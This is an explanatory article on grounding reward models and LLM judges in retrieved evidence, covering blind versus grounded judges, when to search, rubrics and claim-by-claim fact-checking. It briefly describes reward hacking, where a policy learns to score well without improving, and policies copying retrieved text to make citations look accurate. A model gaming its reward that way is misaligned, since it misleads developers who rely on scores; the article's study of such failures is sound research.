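# Grounding Reward Models and LLM Judges in Retrieved Evidence

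## What reward models and LLM judges miss without outside evidence

A reward model is a program that takes a question and an answer and returns a number, higher for a better answer. Developers of language models train it to stand in for human raters, who cannot rate all the text that training produces. An LLM judge, which does similar work, is a large language model (LLM) that receives an answer with grading instructions and writes a score, a choice between two answers or a critique. Where the difference does not matter, "judge" refers to both.

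In their basic form, reward models and LLM judges have no access to sources beyond the text they receive. They can assess whether an answer is clear and on topic, but they can check a date, a price or a dosage only against what they learned in training. That knowledge has gaps and stops at the date when training ended. One remedy is retrieval, in which a program searches for documents that bear on the answer and gives them to the model, whole or condensed, before it assigns a score.

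### How judges arrive at scores, and where the scores go

Most reward models start out as ordinary language models. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, describe a typical case from the AI company OpenAI. They took a language model, removed the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a choice of next word, and trained the remainder to output a single number. The training data consisted of pairs of answers to the same question, each with a person's verdict on which was better. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to question x, the model's estimate of the chance that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is

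P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

A reward model's scores predict which of two responses human raters will prefer. Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead means about a 73% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices, with a tie counting as half a win for each response. If the raters could not tell that a claim was false, their choices do not reflect the error, and a reward model cannot learn about it from them.

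Developers use the scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, known as the policy, writes an answer, receives a score and shifts towards answers that score higher. The policy can learn to write answers that score well without being any better, a failure known as reward hacking, so Nakano and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. In the WebGPT experiments, people preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning against the same reward model.

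LLM judges write their verdicts in words, so they need no special output layer. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM judge as a function that maps the item under review and a supplied context, such as a grading rubric or a reference answer, to a verdict. Developers use these verdicts to rank models, to supply rewards for reinforcement learning and to filter machine-written training data. Mistaken verdicts mislead people who read the rankings, and when developers use them for rewards or filtering, the mistakes carry over into the next model.

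### What evidence adds to the score

Retrieval turns r(x, y) into r(x, y, E), where E is text from outside the answer that the judge can use as evidence to check it. E may be whole documents, a few sentences copied from them, or a summary. A grounded judge receives E, while a blind judge receives only the answer, usually with the question.

You et al. note that a judge without outside evidence may be unable to tell, for example, whether a dosage matches current prescribing information, whether a clinical recommendation agrees with updated guidelines, or whether a cited paper supports the statement that cites it. Without the relevant fact, the judge falls back on its priors and may accept a confidently stated error or mark down a valid answer because the approach is unfamiliar. You et al. add that a judge may also lack evidence about the state of files, databases and running programs, which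 matters when it reviews a software agent's work. Documents do not settle those cases, so someone has to open the file or run the code.

A judge without evidence estimates whether an answer looks right. Adding the evidence E as the third argument of r also changes what the score can mean, because the judge can then compare the answer with E. The value of that comparison depends on what E is and who chose it.

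### Faithful to the documents, or true

Checking an answer against evidence can mean checking whether it is faithful to the documents its writer worked from, or whether it is true. An accurate summary of a mistaken news article is faithful but false. If the writer silently corrects the mistake from memory, the summary becomes true but is no longer faithful. For a faithfulness check, the evidence E is fixed in advance as the documents the writer had. For a truth check, the judge, or a program working for it, has to find documents that bear on the claim, and those documents can themselves be wrong.

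*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) reports that raters often judged answers to be supported by evidence when the answers were not truthful. DeepMind's system, GopherCite, answered each question with a claim and a word-for-word quotation from a web page. It was tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions. When raters saw the quotations, they judged 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported. When raters instead saw the same answers without quotations, next to the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect answers, they marked only 22.4% as truthful. Quoting evidence made little difference to truthfulness on this test, as GopherCite's answers were both truthful and informative 22.2% of the time, compared with 21.2% for the underlying language model, which quoted nothing.

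When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered that they burn them, and quoted a plot summary of *Fahrenheit 451*. The rating guidelines required evidence "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true", so careless instructions do not explain the ratings. Menick and colleagues point to the absence of such edge cases from their training data, and to the more basic problem that hardly anyone publishes a page stating that an energy drink does not cause wings to grow. A system that must quote a source therefore struggles to support the true answer and tends to repeat the slogan. TruthfulQA is adversarial by design, and the gap is probably much smaller on everyday questions.

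Nakano and colleagues give a practical reason for rating whether a claim is supported rather than whether it is true. Truth is hard to rate because a claim may be technical, subjective or vague, but a rater can usually tell whether a given passage supports it. It is also easier to write an unambiguous procedure for rating support, so raters agree more often and each rating is more useful as training data. The drawback is that the system learns to pick references that raters will find convincing, whether or not they fairly represent what is known. Every grounded judge makes this tradeoff. It judges only whether the evidence E supports a claim, and whether that support is a good reason to think the claim true depends on how E was chosen.

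### The same judge with and without the source

The most direct comparison so far of a judge with and without evidence is *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, October 2026), a study by three employees of the company Hosho. Earlier work mostly compared one judge with another, or one grading method with another. Kumar and colleagues kept the model, prompt and scoring the same and varied only what the judge received. On seven public datasets, a judge assessed each item once without the material the item was supposed to respect and once with it. The main judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, repeated parts of the work.

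In one of their cases, a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them. Human annotators marked this reply as contradicting its source. The blind judge found no fault with it in three separate runs, which is understandable, since declining to guess is good practice when information is missing. When given the passages, the same judge flagged the reply and pointed to the first passage, which put the cost at $100 to $300 per square foot and possibly as much as $500.

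Kumar and colleagues draw a general argument from this case. The same reply would be correct if the passages didn't mention cost and wrong if they gave a price. A blind judge receives identical text in both situations, so it has no basis for giving different verdicts, and any single verdict is wrong in one of them. A more capable model would have the same problem, because the difference is absent from its input. The argument is strongest for facts specific to a case, such as the contents of three particular passages. For general facts about the world, the judge can also draw on its own knowledge, and only measurement can show how often that is good enough.

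Kumar and colleagues made their cleanest measurement on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They drew 1,100 claims, 100 from each of its eleven parts, split evenly between the two labels. They scored the judges by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items caught and the share of correct items passed, so chance is 0.5. Across the three judges, blind scores ran from 0.565 to 0.587 and grounded scores from 0.775 to 0.795. The weakest grounded judge beat the best blind one by almost 0.19. The most expensive judge costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, yet the blind scores differed by at most 0.022. As Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, three judges make a narrow range, so the similar blind scores do not prove that no blind judge could do better.

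With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the gain varied a great deal between datasets:

| Dataset and material judged | Balanced accuracy, blind | Balanced accuracy, grounded |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact, single claims | 0.575 | 0.795 |
| FRANK, sentences from news summaries | 0.565 | 0.769 |
| HaluEval, answers to questions | 0.645 | 0.852 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.614 | 0.639 |
| HaluEval, summaries of long documents | 0.689 | 0.700 |

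The last two gains are within noise. In those cases the judge had the right material but apparently could not use it. In translation from English into German and Russian, the judge did worse when it could see the source sentence, finding 7 to 11 percentage points fewer of the errors that professional translators had marked.

A judge that can't see the source article is often too harsh. On FRANK's news summaries, it caught 93% of the faulty sentences but also flagged 80% of the correct ones, so its flags were of little use. Given the article, the judge flagged only 31% of the correct sentences and caught slightly fewer of the faulty ones.

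The choice of judge also mattered in the study, but a better judge helped mainly when it had the source to check against. On RAGTruth, the dataset behind the second-floor case, Kumar and colleagues scored how well each judge located the marked errors. They used F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged errors that are real. Opus 4.8 scored 0.217 without the source, below Gemini 2.5 Flash with the source at 0.336. With the source, Opus scored 0.476, the best of the three results.

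There are several reasons to be cautious about these figures. The researchers work for a company, and they recorded their predictions before the runs in a private repository that outsiders cannot inspect. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the criteria set in advance. Most of the quantitative predictions derived from their theory failed. Predictions about the simple contrast between blind and grounded judges did much better, and all three predictions about the LLM-AggreFact comparison across judges held. On RAGTruth, one headline gain in errors found depends on an automatic matching step and disappears when the matching is stricter. The LLM-AggreFact scores do not require this step.

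The choice of task matters more for anyone who plans to use retrieval. LLM-AggreFact labels record whether a document supports a claim, so they measure faithfulness to that document. A blind judge has to guess what the document says, so it should score roughly at chance. A judge that checks well-known facts for truth would presumably start higher, which leaves less for evidence to add. In the main comparison, the grounded judge also received exactly the right source without having to search for it. Because the labels depend only on that source, outdated information in it could not count against the judge. The rise from below 0.6 to almost 0.8 shows how much the right document helps, and a search engine that returns the wrong page, or half of the right one, will help less. Other experiments in the same study found that unsuitable material can do harm, that a small part of the source provides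 most of the benefit, and that a system that revises its answers on a blind judge's advice can make them worse.

### From quoted evidence to judges that search

Reward models have used evidence for about as long as chatbots have cited their sources. In 2021, WebGPT let a version of the language model GPT-3 browse the web through a text interface and save passages as references. Its reward model, trained on about 16,000 human comparisons, scored each answer together with the question and those references. GopherCite followed in 2022. Its reward model received only the quotation selected by the answering model, not the full page, so that it would work from the same material as the human raters. Later that year, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) applied the method to dialogue with DeepMind's Sparrow. Raters chose among four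 replies, two written with a search result and two without, which taught the reward model both which reply was better and when evidence was worth showing. The model also learned to predict whether raters would call a reply supported and plausible, a label they gave to 78% of the replies for which Sparrow offered evidence. In all three systems, the evidence came from the answering side, and the reward model could not search for contradictory evidence.

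*Themis*, the reward model described in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2023), runs its own searches. It works in five stages. The first four produce ordinary text, in which the model considers whether it needs an outside tool, writes the call to that tool, records the result and composes a rationale. In the fifth, a final layer turns that text into a single score. You et al. now use the term "Agent-as-a-Judge" for judges that gather evidence or run their own checks. They compared five of these on three common benchmarks and found uneven gains, but they note that such benchmarks mostly test agreement with preferences and are a poor test of how well a judge finds evidence.

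A judge that relies on retrieved evidence needs more than a search box. The work falls into seven steps, and a mistake in an early one carries through to the score:

1. Decide whether the answer needs outside evidence, and what the judge should receive.
2. Search for documents that bear on the claims in the answer.
3. Screen out unreliable sources and evidence that no longer applies.
4. Condense what remains without changing what it says.
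5. Judge the answer by that evidence.
6. Test the judge on answers whose faults are already known.
7. Train the policy on the scores.

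## Deciding when to retrieve and what to show the judge

Many answers that a judge scores contain few claims that a document could confirm or refute. If a user asks for a birthday poem or a more polite version of an email, a search takes time and money and returns pages that don't help the judge decide which answer is better. But a long answer about a medieval tower may contain twenty names, dates and measurements, any of which could be wrong. A grounded judge therefore needs a rule for when to search, and its developers must choose what evidence to show it.

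### An agent that searches only when a search fits

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), a team from Apple and the University of Cambridge, built such a rule into a judge that they describe in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* Their "evaluation agent" compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. It works as follows:

1. **Assess the domain.** A language model reads each answer and fills in a short form. For web search, the form asks whether the text contains facts that a search could check, whether it could come from a wiki page, and whether it is really a maths solution or a word count. It also asks for a rating from 0 to 5 of how likely a search is to help.
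2. **Run the tools that fit.** The fact-checker, a version of an earlier program called SAFE, splits the answer into single facts and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. It then searches the web, by default up to three times per fact, and marks the fact as true or false. Two other tools run code to test programs and calculations.
3. **Decide.** A language model receives both answers with the tool results and names the better answer.
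4. **Otherwise, fall back.** If no tool fits, the agent returns the verdict of an ordinary LLM judge. If a tool fits only one of the two answers, the agent falls back half the time, at random.

To test the fact-checker, Findeis and colleagues built pairs of answers that differed in little but accuracy. They took 100 prompts from LongFact, a set of questions that call for long factual answers, and had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each. They then added one to three errors to one answer in each pair by hand, changing a number, a name or a date without altering the style. They also corrected any obvious mistakes they noticed in the other answer. In one pair, the Leaning Tower of Pisa has eight storeys in the better answer and nine in the worse one.

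With a simple prompt that asked for the better text, GPT-4o picked the more accurate answer 63% of the time. The agent raised this to 81%. With the longer prompt from ArenaHard, a widely used benchmark, GPT-4o scored 78% without tools, and the agent raised this only to 80%. Three human annotators chose a tie in 18% of cases and picked the more accurate answer in about 77% of the rest.

A better prompt alone thus produced 15 of the 18 points that retrieval appeared to add. The two agent scores also come from almost the same system, because the agent fell back on the ordinary judge for only 2.2% of the LongFact pairs, and Findeis and colleagues reused the same tool runs and decisions for each comparison. The main difference between the comparisons was the judge used as the baseline. With 100 pairs, a gain of two points is two pairs, which is too few to rule out chance.

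The ArenaHard prompt has the judge write its own answer before it compares the other two. This presumably makes the judge draw on facts from its training, and GPT-4o's training covered the Leaning Tower of Pisa well. Writing an answer first should help less with recent or obscure facts. The experiment also doesn't show what a fact check would add to a judge with a good prompt, because the agent always makes its final decision with a short one. Still, the value of retrieval is best measured as the gain over a judge whose prompt has already been improved. Today's judges are stronger than GPT-4o and may need even less help with well-documented subjects.

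Findeis and colleagues found that giving GPT-4o web search and a code interpreter without the agent's fixed steps brought no notable improvement on any of four datasets. With the ArenaHard prompt, the model often failed to follow the required output format, so its reply contained no readable verdict. They also tested Themis, the earlier reward model that makes its own tool calls, and it scored between 48.0% and 49.5%, no better than chance. They could not rule out a fault in their own setup, and the Themis code tool expects test cases that their data did not contain.

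### When the tools do not fit

A judge in regular use will receive many prompts that its tools do not suit. Findeis and colleagues tested this case on the chat and safety parts of RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences. The agent fell back on the ordinary judge for 73.9% of these pairs, and agreement with the correct verdicts dropped by at most about two points.

They then read through 30 cases in which the agent used a tool and reached the wrong verdict. In nine of them, it picked the wrong tool. Some of these nine were harmful requests, where the better reply is a refusal. The agent checked the facts in both replies and preferred the more accurate one, which can be the one that helps with the request. In 18 of the 30 cases, the ordinary judge was also wrong, so the tools failed to correct the error rather than causing it.

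Tools can also add noise on tasks that judges already handle well. On simple programming tasks, where judges based on GPT-4-class models already scored above 97%, running the code lowered agreement by up to nine points. Findeis and colleagues recommend limiting each tool to a narrow domain of tasks where there is good reason to expect a benefit.

### Searching when the judge is unsure

The Apple and Cambridge agent decides whether to retrieve by looking at the answer, while the system in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses the judge's uncertainty. The judge first assesses the answer from its own knowledge, and the system estimates how uncertain the verdict is. If the uncertainty is low enough, the verdict stands without a search. Otherwise the system searches the web with the original question, adds the titles, snippets and URLs of the top results to the prompt, and has the judge assess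 the answer again. If the judge is still too uncertain, it can abstain. The system sets its uncertainty thresholds on a separate calibration set.

Retrieving only when the judge's confidence is low saves searches on easy cases, but it never triggers a search when the judge is confident and wrong. The calibration set can show how common such cases are only if its answers resemble those the judge will evaluate later. A judge calibrated on last year's questions may be just as confident on this year's questions but right less often.

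The judge's familiarity with the subject is another signal for when to retrieve. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as judges of whether a user's request is safe. One of their datasets, NovelPrompts, has 194 English prompts with slang or events from after July 2024, close to the judges' training cutoffs. Adding a short explanation of the new term raised the judges' F1 score by 0.06 on average and brought some smaller models close to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a second dataset, in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explanations of regional terms did not consistently help, probably because the terms were already familiar to most of the judges.

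Alloula and colleagues also found that judges changed their verdicts more often on prompts containing words rare in web text. A program can easily detect dates and rare words without relying on the judge's view of its own reliability. A system could search whenever an answer contains checkable facts and either the judge is unsure or the subject is recent or obscure. None of these studies tested that combination.

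### The source or a reference answer

A faithfulness check requires the source the answer was written from. Many developers also have a reference answer, one accepted as correct, because their test sets include one. It is shorter than the source and easier to compare with the answer under review. Kumar and colleagues, who showed the value of the right source by comparing blind and grounded judges, also tested whether a reference answer could replace or supplement the source.

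On FRANK's news summaries, it could do neither. When they gave the judge a summary written by a person in place of the article, it did slightly worse than the blind judge. When they put the same summary beside the article, it undid most of the good that the article had done:

| Material given to the judge | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither article nor reference | 0.565 | 0.544 |
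| Reference summary only | 0.552 | 0.535 |
| Article only | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 0.579 |

Showing the judge the article raised its precision, the share of flagged sentences that contain an error, by 0.195. Adding the reference summary removed 0.160 of that gain, or 82%. With both texts, the judge caught 93% of the faulty sentences, up from 84% with the article alone, but it also flagged 70% of the correct sentences, up from 31%.

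Kumar and colleagues explain this by noting that two good summaries of an article can select different facts. If a correct sentence mentions something the reference summary omits, a judge that compares the two summaries will find no support for it. The article would supply that support, but finding the right passage is harder than comparing two short summaries. This account of why the reference wins out is their interpretation, though two repeat runs gave similar scores.

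Questions with a single correct answer gave the opposite result. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference answer alone and 0.852 with the supporting text alone. Adding the reference to the supporting text raised balanced accuracy by 0.051. Part of the reference's advantage is trivial, because a correct answer to these questions repeats the reference, and the judge can pass it by matching the words. Matching helps less on wrong answers, where the judge caught 88.2% with the reference and 85.0% with the supporting text. A reference answer is good evidence when it is the only acceptable answer, provided that it is correct and the judge does not overrule it.

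Even the question can mislead a judge that has no evidence. On the same HaluEval task, a judge without evidence flagged 54% of the correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it saw only the answer. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the judge to guess an answer and then mark down anything that differed. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the cause is uncertain. Any guesses were probably poor, since two other models that answered these questions from memory got only 32% and 45% right. Recalling an answer first may well have helped GPT-4o with the Leaning Tower, but it can do harm when the judge does not know the subject.

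### The harm done by a wrong document

Fact-checking often relies on web pages, and a search engine may return pages on the wrong subject. Kumar and colleagues simulated this on RAGTruth by giving the judge the source from a different item of the same type and length.

Giving the judge the wrong source made it flag more errors, whether or not they were real. It raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer with no source, 20.9 with the wrong source and 7.5 with the right one. It found 61% of real errors with no source, 76% with the wrong source and 92% with the right one. The rise from 61% to 76% occurred only because some of the many extra flags happened to match real errors. Irrelevant documents did much less harm when the right source was also present. Adding two, five or ten of them lowered the share of errors found by only 2 to 5 points.

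The safety judges that Alloula and colleagues tested were far less sensitive. Shuffling the explanations so that each prompt came with one for an unrelated term barely changed the judges' scores in either dataset.

The judges' different tasks help reconcile the two results. In Kumar's experiment, the judge checked an answer against a document presented as its source. An unrelated document supports nothing in the answer, so a judge that follows its instructions has grounds to flag every sentence. In the safety experiment, the judge had to decide whether a request was harmful, and a definition of a word that does not appear in the request gives no reason to decide either way. The irrelevant definitions were also short and easy to recognise as irrelevant, while Kumar's wrong sources looked plausible. Finally, the safety judges had strong priors from training and rarely changed their verdicts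 for any reason, so they were stable partly because they tended not to use context at all.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so this explanation is a conjecture. If it is right, a wrong document is most dangerous in fact-checking, because the judge treats missing support as a sign of error. Kumar and colleagues recommend giving the judge the system's own evidence or none. A judge that works from web pages cannot follow this advice exactly, but it can at least discard pages that do not discuss the claim.

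### Written rules

Some judgments depend on written rules, such as a company's policy on what its chatbot may discuss. A judge's training won't have covered these rules, so there is reason to supply them. But Alloula and colleagues found that judges often ignore such rules even when the prompt includes them.

Without the safety rules in the prompt, the judges performed about as well as before, apparently because they were applying similar norms learned in training. The judges were then given different rules. In one version, any mention of self-harm was acceptable and any mention of sexual content was not. In a stricter version, even a neutral question about where to find help with self-harm counted as unsafe. On the multilingual dataset, the new rules should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%.

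The judges could follow unfamiliar rules that did not conflict with their training. Most made no mistakes under an absurd rule that only ball sports were unsafe. The words "safe" and "unsafe" seemed to be part of the problem. When Alloula and colleagues kept the rules but had the judges sort prompts into "1" and "2", the judges adapted more than twice as well, though still imperfectly. Neutral labels are easy to try with any judge that has to apply unusual rules.

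Rules can also help by telling the judge what counts as an error. On 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues found that a list of specific requirements removed about 3.6 false alarms per error-free answer, while the entire gain in errors found came from the source. They separated these effects after their original prediction had failed, so the finding needs confirmation. It suggests that a judge can benefit from both rules, which reduce false alarms, and documents, which help it find errors.

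### Rubrics built from retrieved passages

An open research question, such as whether different types of alcohol affect people differently, has no single reference answer, and the relevant pages may not fit in one prompt. One solution is to retrieve the pages in advance and use them to write a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge applies one by one. The judge then needs only the answer and the rubric. This is especially useful in training, where a judge may score many answers to the same question.

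Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a way to build such rubrics in *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs*. Their program searches a collection of web passages with the question, then uses each result to write new queries, for instance by replacing a name or changing a time period. It discards passages whose dates do not fit the question and continues until it finds nothing new. A language model then extracts short factual statements, called nuggets, from the passages. It drops nuggets with no solid connection to the question, merges duplicates and labels each of the rest "vital" or "okay".

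To score an answer, a small model called Search-Gen-V reads it paragraph by paragraph and decides how well it supports each nugget. The score is a weighted average:

score = (w₁v₁ + … + wₖvₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Here w is 1 for a vital nugget and 0.5 for an okay one, and v is 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Suppose a rubric has two vital nuggets and one okay nugget. An answer that fully supports one vital nugget, partially supports the other and omits the okay one scores 1.5 out of 2.5, or 0.6.

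On long research reports, Search-Gen-V, which has 4 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 0.57, close to the 0.61 of a model with 235 billion. These scores measure agreement with labels from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, not how often those labels were right. Building the rubric took one to two hours per question, and Ma and colleagues had not yet used the rubric scores to train a policy. The formula rewards an answer for the facts it includes but does not penalize a false statement that matches no nugget, so a judge that uses such a rubric still needs a separate check for errors.

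Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) did use such rubrics to train the research model in *DR Tulu*. They argue that a language model that writes a rubric from its own knowledge can miss evidence and subtle errors. So they search the web with each question and have GPT-4.1 write the first criteria from the results. During training, GPT-4.1 also receives several of the policy's answers, with the pages the policy found, and adds criteria. Some of these reward useful information that the existing rubric lacks, while others penalise bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look accurate. The program drops any criterion on which all the answers score the same, since it can't distinguish between them.

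Training with these rubrics and smaller rewards for format, searching and citations raised the model's average score on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. This gain reflects the whole training method, so it does not show how much the retrieved evidence contributed. One risk of the method is that an unreliable page can influence both the answer and the standard by which the judge scores it, because some criteria come from pages that the policy found.

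### Matching the evidence to the question

The table below gives a reasonable starting point for each kind of judgment. The advice on sources and reference answers has the most direct experimental support, though much of that support comes from a single study.

| What the judge has to decide | What to give it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an answer is faithful to its source | The source, without a reference summary | A wrong source multiplies false alarms |
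| Whether an answer is right when only one answer is correct | The reference answer, and the source if there is one | The reference may be wrong or out of date |
| Whether a long factual answer contains errors | Web pages that address each claim | Pages on the wrong subject make correct claims look unsupported |
| Whether a request or answer with a new term or recent event is acceptable | A short, current explanation | Some judges make little use of it |
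| Whether an answer covers an open research question well | A rubric built from retrieved passages | False statements outside the rubric may cost nothing |
| Whether an answer follows an organisation's rules | The written rules, with neutral labels | The judge may apply the norms of its training instead |
| Whether a program or calculation is correct | The result of running it | On easy tasks, the tool may add more noise than information |
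| Which reply has the better style, or whether to refuse | The prompt and the replies only | A fact check may favour an accurate reply over a proper refusal |

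## Searching for evidence on the claims in an answer

A judge can check a long factual answer only if the search returns pages that address the answer's claims, so the check depends heavily on the search queries. The program can search for each claim separately, search once for the whole answer, or let the judge write its own queries as it works. These methods use anywhere from one search per answer to more than a hundred, and each tends to miss different errors.

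### A question whose answer changed

Suppose a user asks whether US federal courts must defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of a statute it administers when the statute is silent or ambiguous. The Supreme Court held that they should in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). It overruled that decision in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges may still consider the agency's view, but they now have to decide for themselves what the statute means.

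A judge has to compare two answers. Answer A says no, because *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron* in 2024. Answer B says yes, under *Chevron*. A program that searches claim by claim might proceed like this:

| Claim | Query | Pages that may come back |
|---|---|---|
| A1: US federal courts do not have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute | do US federal courts have to defer to agency reading of ambiguous statute | Law-firm notes from after June 2024, mixed with older guides that explain the duty to defer |
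| A2: *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron* in 2024 | Loper Bright 2024 overruled Chevron | The 2024 opinion and commentary on it, plus news stories from 2023 that describe the case as pending |
| B1: US federal courts must defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute | courts must defer to agency reasonable interpretation Chevron | Lecture notes, textbook chapters and court opinions from before 2024, perhaps with a few newer pages |
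| B2: *Chevron* established a rule of deference | Chevron established rule of deference to agencies | Pages of any date, nearly all of which agree |

Most of the older pages were accurate when written. The name *Loper Bright* rarely appears in legal writing from before the litigation, so a query containing it returns mostly recent pages. A query built from answer B's wording favours the four decades of material on the old rule. Searching with each answer's wording therefore tends to find pages that support that answer, and a judge that checks the two separately may find both well supported.

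### Searching claim by claim

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for this method. It measures the accuracy of biographies written by language models. People split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and checked every fact against Wikipedia. Judging whole biographies or even whole sentences would have been too crude, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The human work cost about $4 per biography. An automatic version, in which a language model splits the biography and checks each fact against retrieved Wikipedia passages, estimated the same scores with an error of less than 2%.

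SAFE, the program that Findeis and colleagues adapted for their fact-checker, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search in 2024. VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, presented as a remedy for faults in both programs, ignores statements that no search could settle. The three programs share most of their steps:

1. **Split the answer into claims.** FActScore and SAFE extract everything. VeriScore extracts only statements about events or states in the world and skips opinions, advice and fiction.
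2. **Make each claim self-contained.** "The decision overruled it" has to become "*Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*". SAFE rewrites claims in a separate step. VeriScore shows the model the neighbouring sentences during the split, so that it can fill in names straight away.
3. **Write a query.** SAFE has a language model write up to five queries per claim, one after another, each in light of the results so far. VeriScore uses the claim itself as the query.
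4. **Collect the results.** VeriScore keeps the title, snippet and link of up to ten results and does not open the pages.
5. **Label the claim.** A language model compares the claim with the results and marks it as supported or unsupported.
6. **Combine the labels into a score.**

FActScore's result is simply the share of claims that have support. An answer with one safe claim can therefore score 100%. VeriScore counters this by combining that share, P, with a measure of how much the answer covers, R. If S is the number of supported claims, C the number of claims in the answer and K the typical number for that kind of question, then

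P = S / C,  R = min(S / K, 1),  score = 2PR / (P + R)

An answer with 15 supported claims out of 20, where 25 is typical, has P = 0.75 and R = 0.6, which gives a score of 0.67. Song and colleagues concede that the score favours long answers, even when a question needs only a short one.

Each additional claim takes more calls, time and money to check. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) calculated that VeriScore needs 60 calls and about 100 seconds for a typical answer of 14 sentences: 14 calls to split it into claims, 23 searches, and 23 calls to label the claims. SAFE can need 13 calls for a single claim: two to prepare it, five to write queries, five searches and one verdict. Running the calls in parallel saves time but not money. With commercial models, VeriScore cost $1,038 for 400 answers, or about $2.60 each, which led Song and colleagues to train smaller open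 models to do the same work.

Splitting an answer badly into claims is a common source of error. Song and colleagues found that SAFE turned one sentence about Napoleon's house on St Helena into four overlapping claims, from "Longwood House is a place" to the claim that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. A single fact can then count four times. SAFE also extracted "3.2 is a number", a trivial claim that raises the score because any search will confirm it. Three annotators who compared lists of claims from SAFE and VeriScore preferred VeriScore's about 93% of the time.

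Splitting can also remove the part of an answer that needs checking. Song and colleagues cite a sentence saying that a 1968 championship win "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A search can confirm the win and the reputation without showing that the win strengthened the reputation. In the *Chevron* example, a splitter that reduces answer B to "*Chevron* established a rule of deference" keeps a true statement about 1984 and drops the false one about today. A self-contained legal claim needs a jurisdiction and a date, just as a self-contained biographical claim needs a name in place of "he".

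A query can repeat the answer's mistake, especially when the program uses the claim as the query. For example, a search for the statement that courts must defer under *Chevron* tends to return pages that resemble that statement. It would be sensible to add one query based only on the user's question and another about whether the rule has changed, though none of the three programs requires either.

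Despite its cost, the claim-by-claim method suits audits and final tests, where developers need to know which statement failed and why. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main measure of accuracy, now with GPT-5 as the underlying model. The method is harder to use in reinforcement learning, which may need scores for many thousands of answers, unless developers collect the evidence beforehand.

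### Searching once for the whole answer

A cheaper approach leaves the answer in one piece:

1. Use the question and the full answer as the query.
2. Collect the best-matching documents in one bundle.
3. Give the judge the question, the answer and the bundle in a single prompt.
4. Have it return one verdict on the whole answer, or a list of claims with a label for each.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses the simplest form of this method as a training reward. The program retrieves the documents most similar to the question and answer combined, then asks a language model whether anything in them contradicts the answer. The reward is 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Each check takes one retrieval and one model call, no matter how many claims the answer contains.

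VeriFastScore is a compromise between this and the claim-by-claim method. It sends each sentence of the answer to Google as a query and joins the resulting snippets, about 186 for a typical answer, into one prompt. A small model based on Llama 3.1 8B then extracts and labels all the claims in a single pass. Rajendhran and colleagues trained it on about 9,000 answers that VeriScore had already processed. They report that it runs 6.6 times faster than VeriScore, though their average times, about 23 seconds against 104, imply a ratio closer to 4.5.

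VeriFastScore's scores agree fairly well with VeriScore's, with a correlation of 0.80 across answers. They agree less on individual claims. VeriFastScore gave the same label to 66% of VeriScore's claims, gave a different label to about 18%, and missed 15%. Part of the difference comes from the evidence, because only 17% of the web addresses that VeriScore found also turned up in the searches by sentence. These figures measure agreement with VeriScore, whose own labels contain mistakes. GPT-4o, a general model without special training for the single pass, did much worse. With three worked examples in its prompt, it reached a correlation of only 0.33 and found no checkable claims in 29% of the answers.

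Searching with the whole answer tends to find pages on its main subject and miss those that cover a minor detail, such as a date in the fourth paragraph. Searching with one sentence at a time helps, but a sentence that begins "This led to" makes a poor query because what "this" refers to is in an earlier sentence. A judge that checks only for contradictions will accept any made-up claim that the retrieved documents don't mention.

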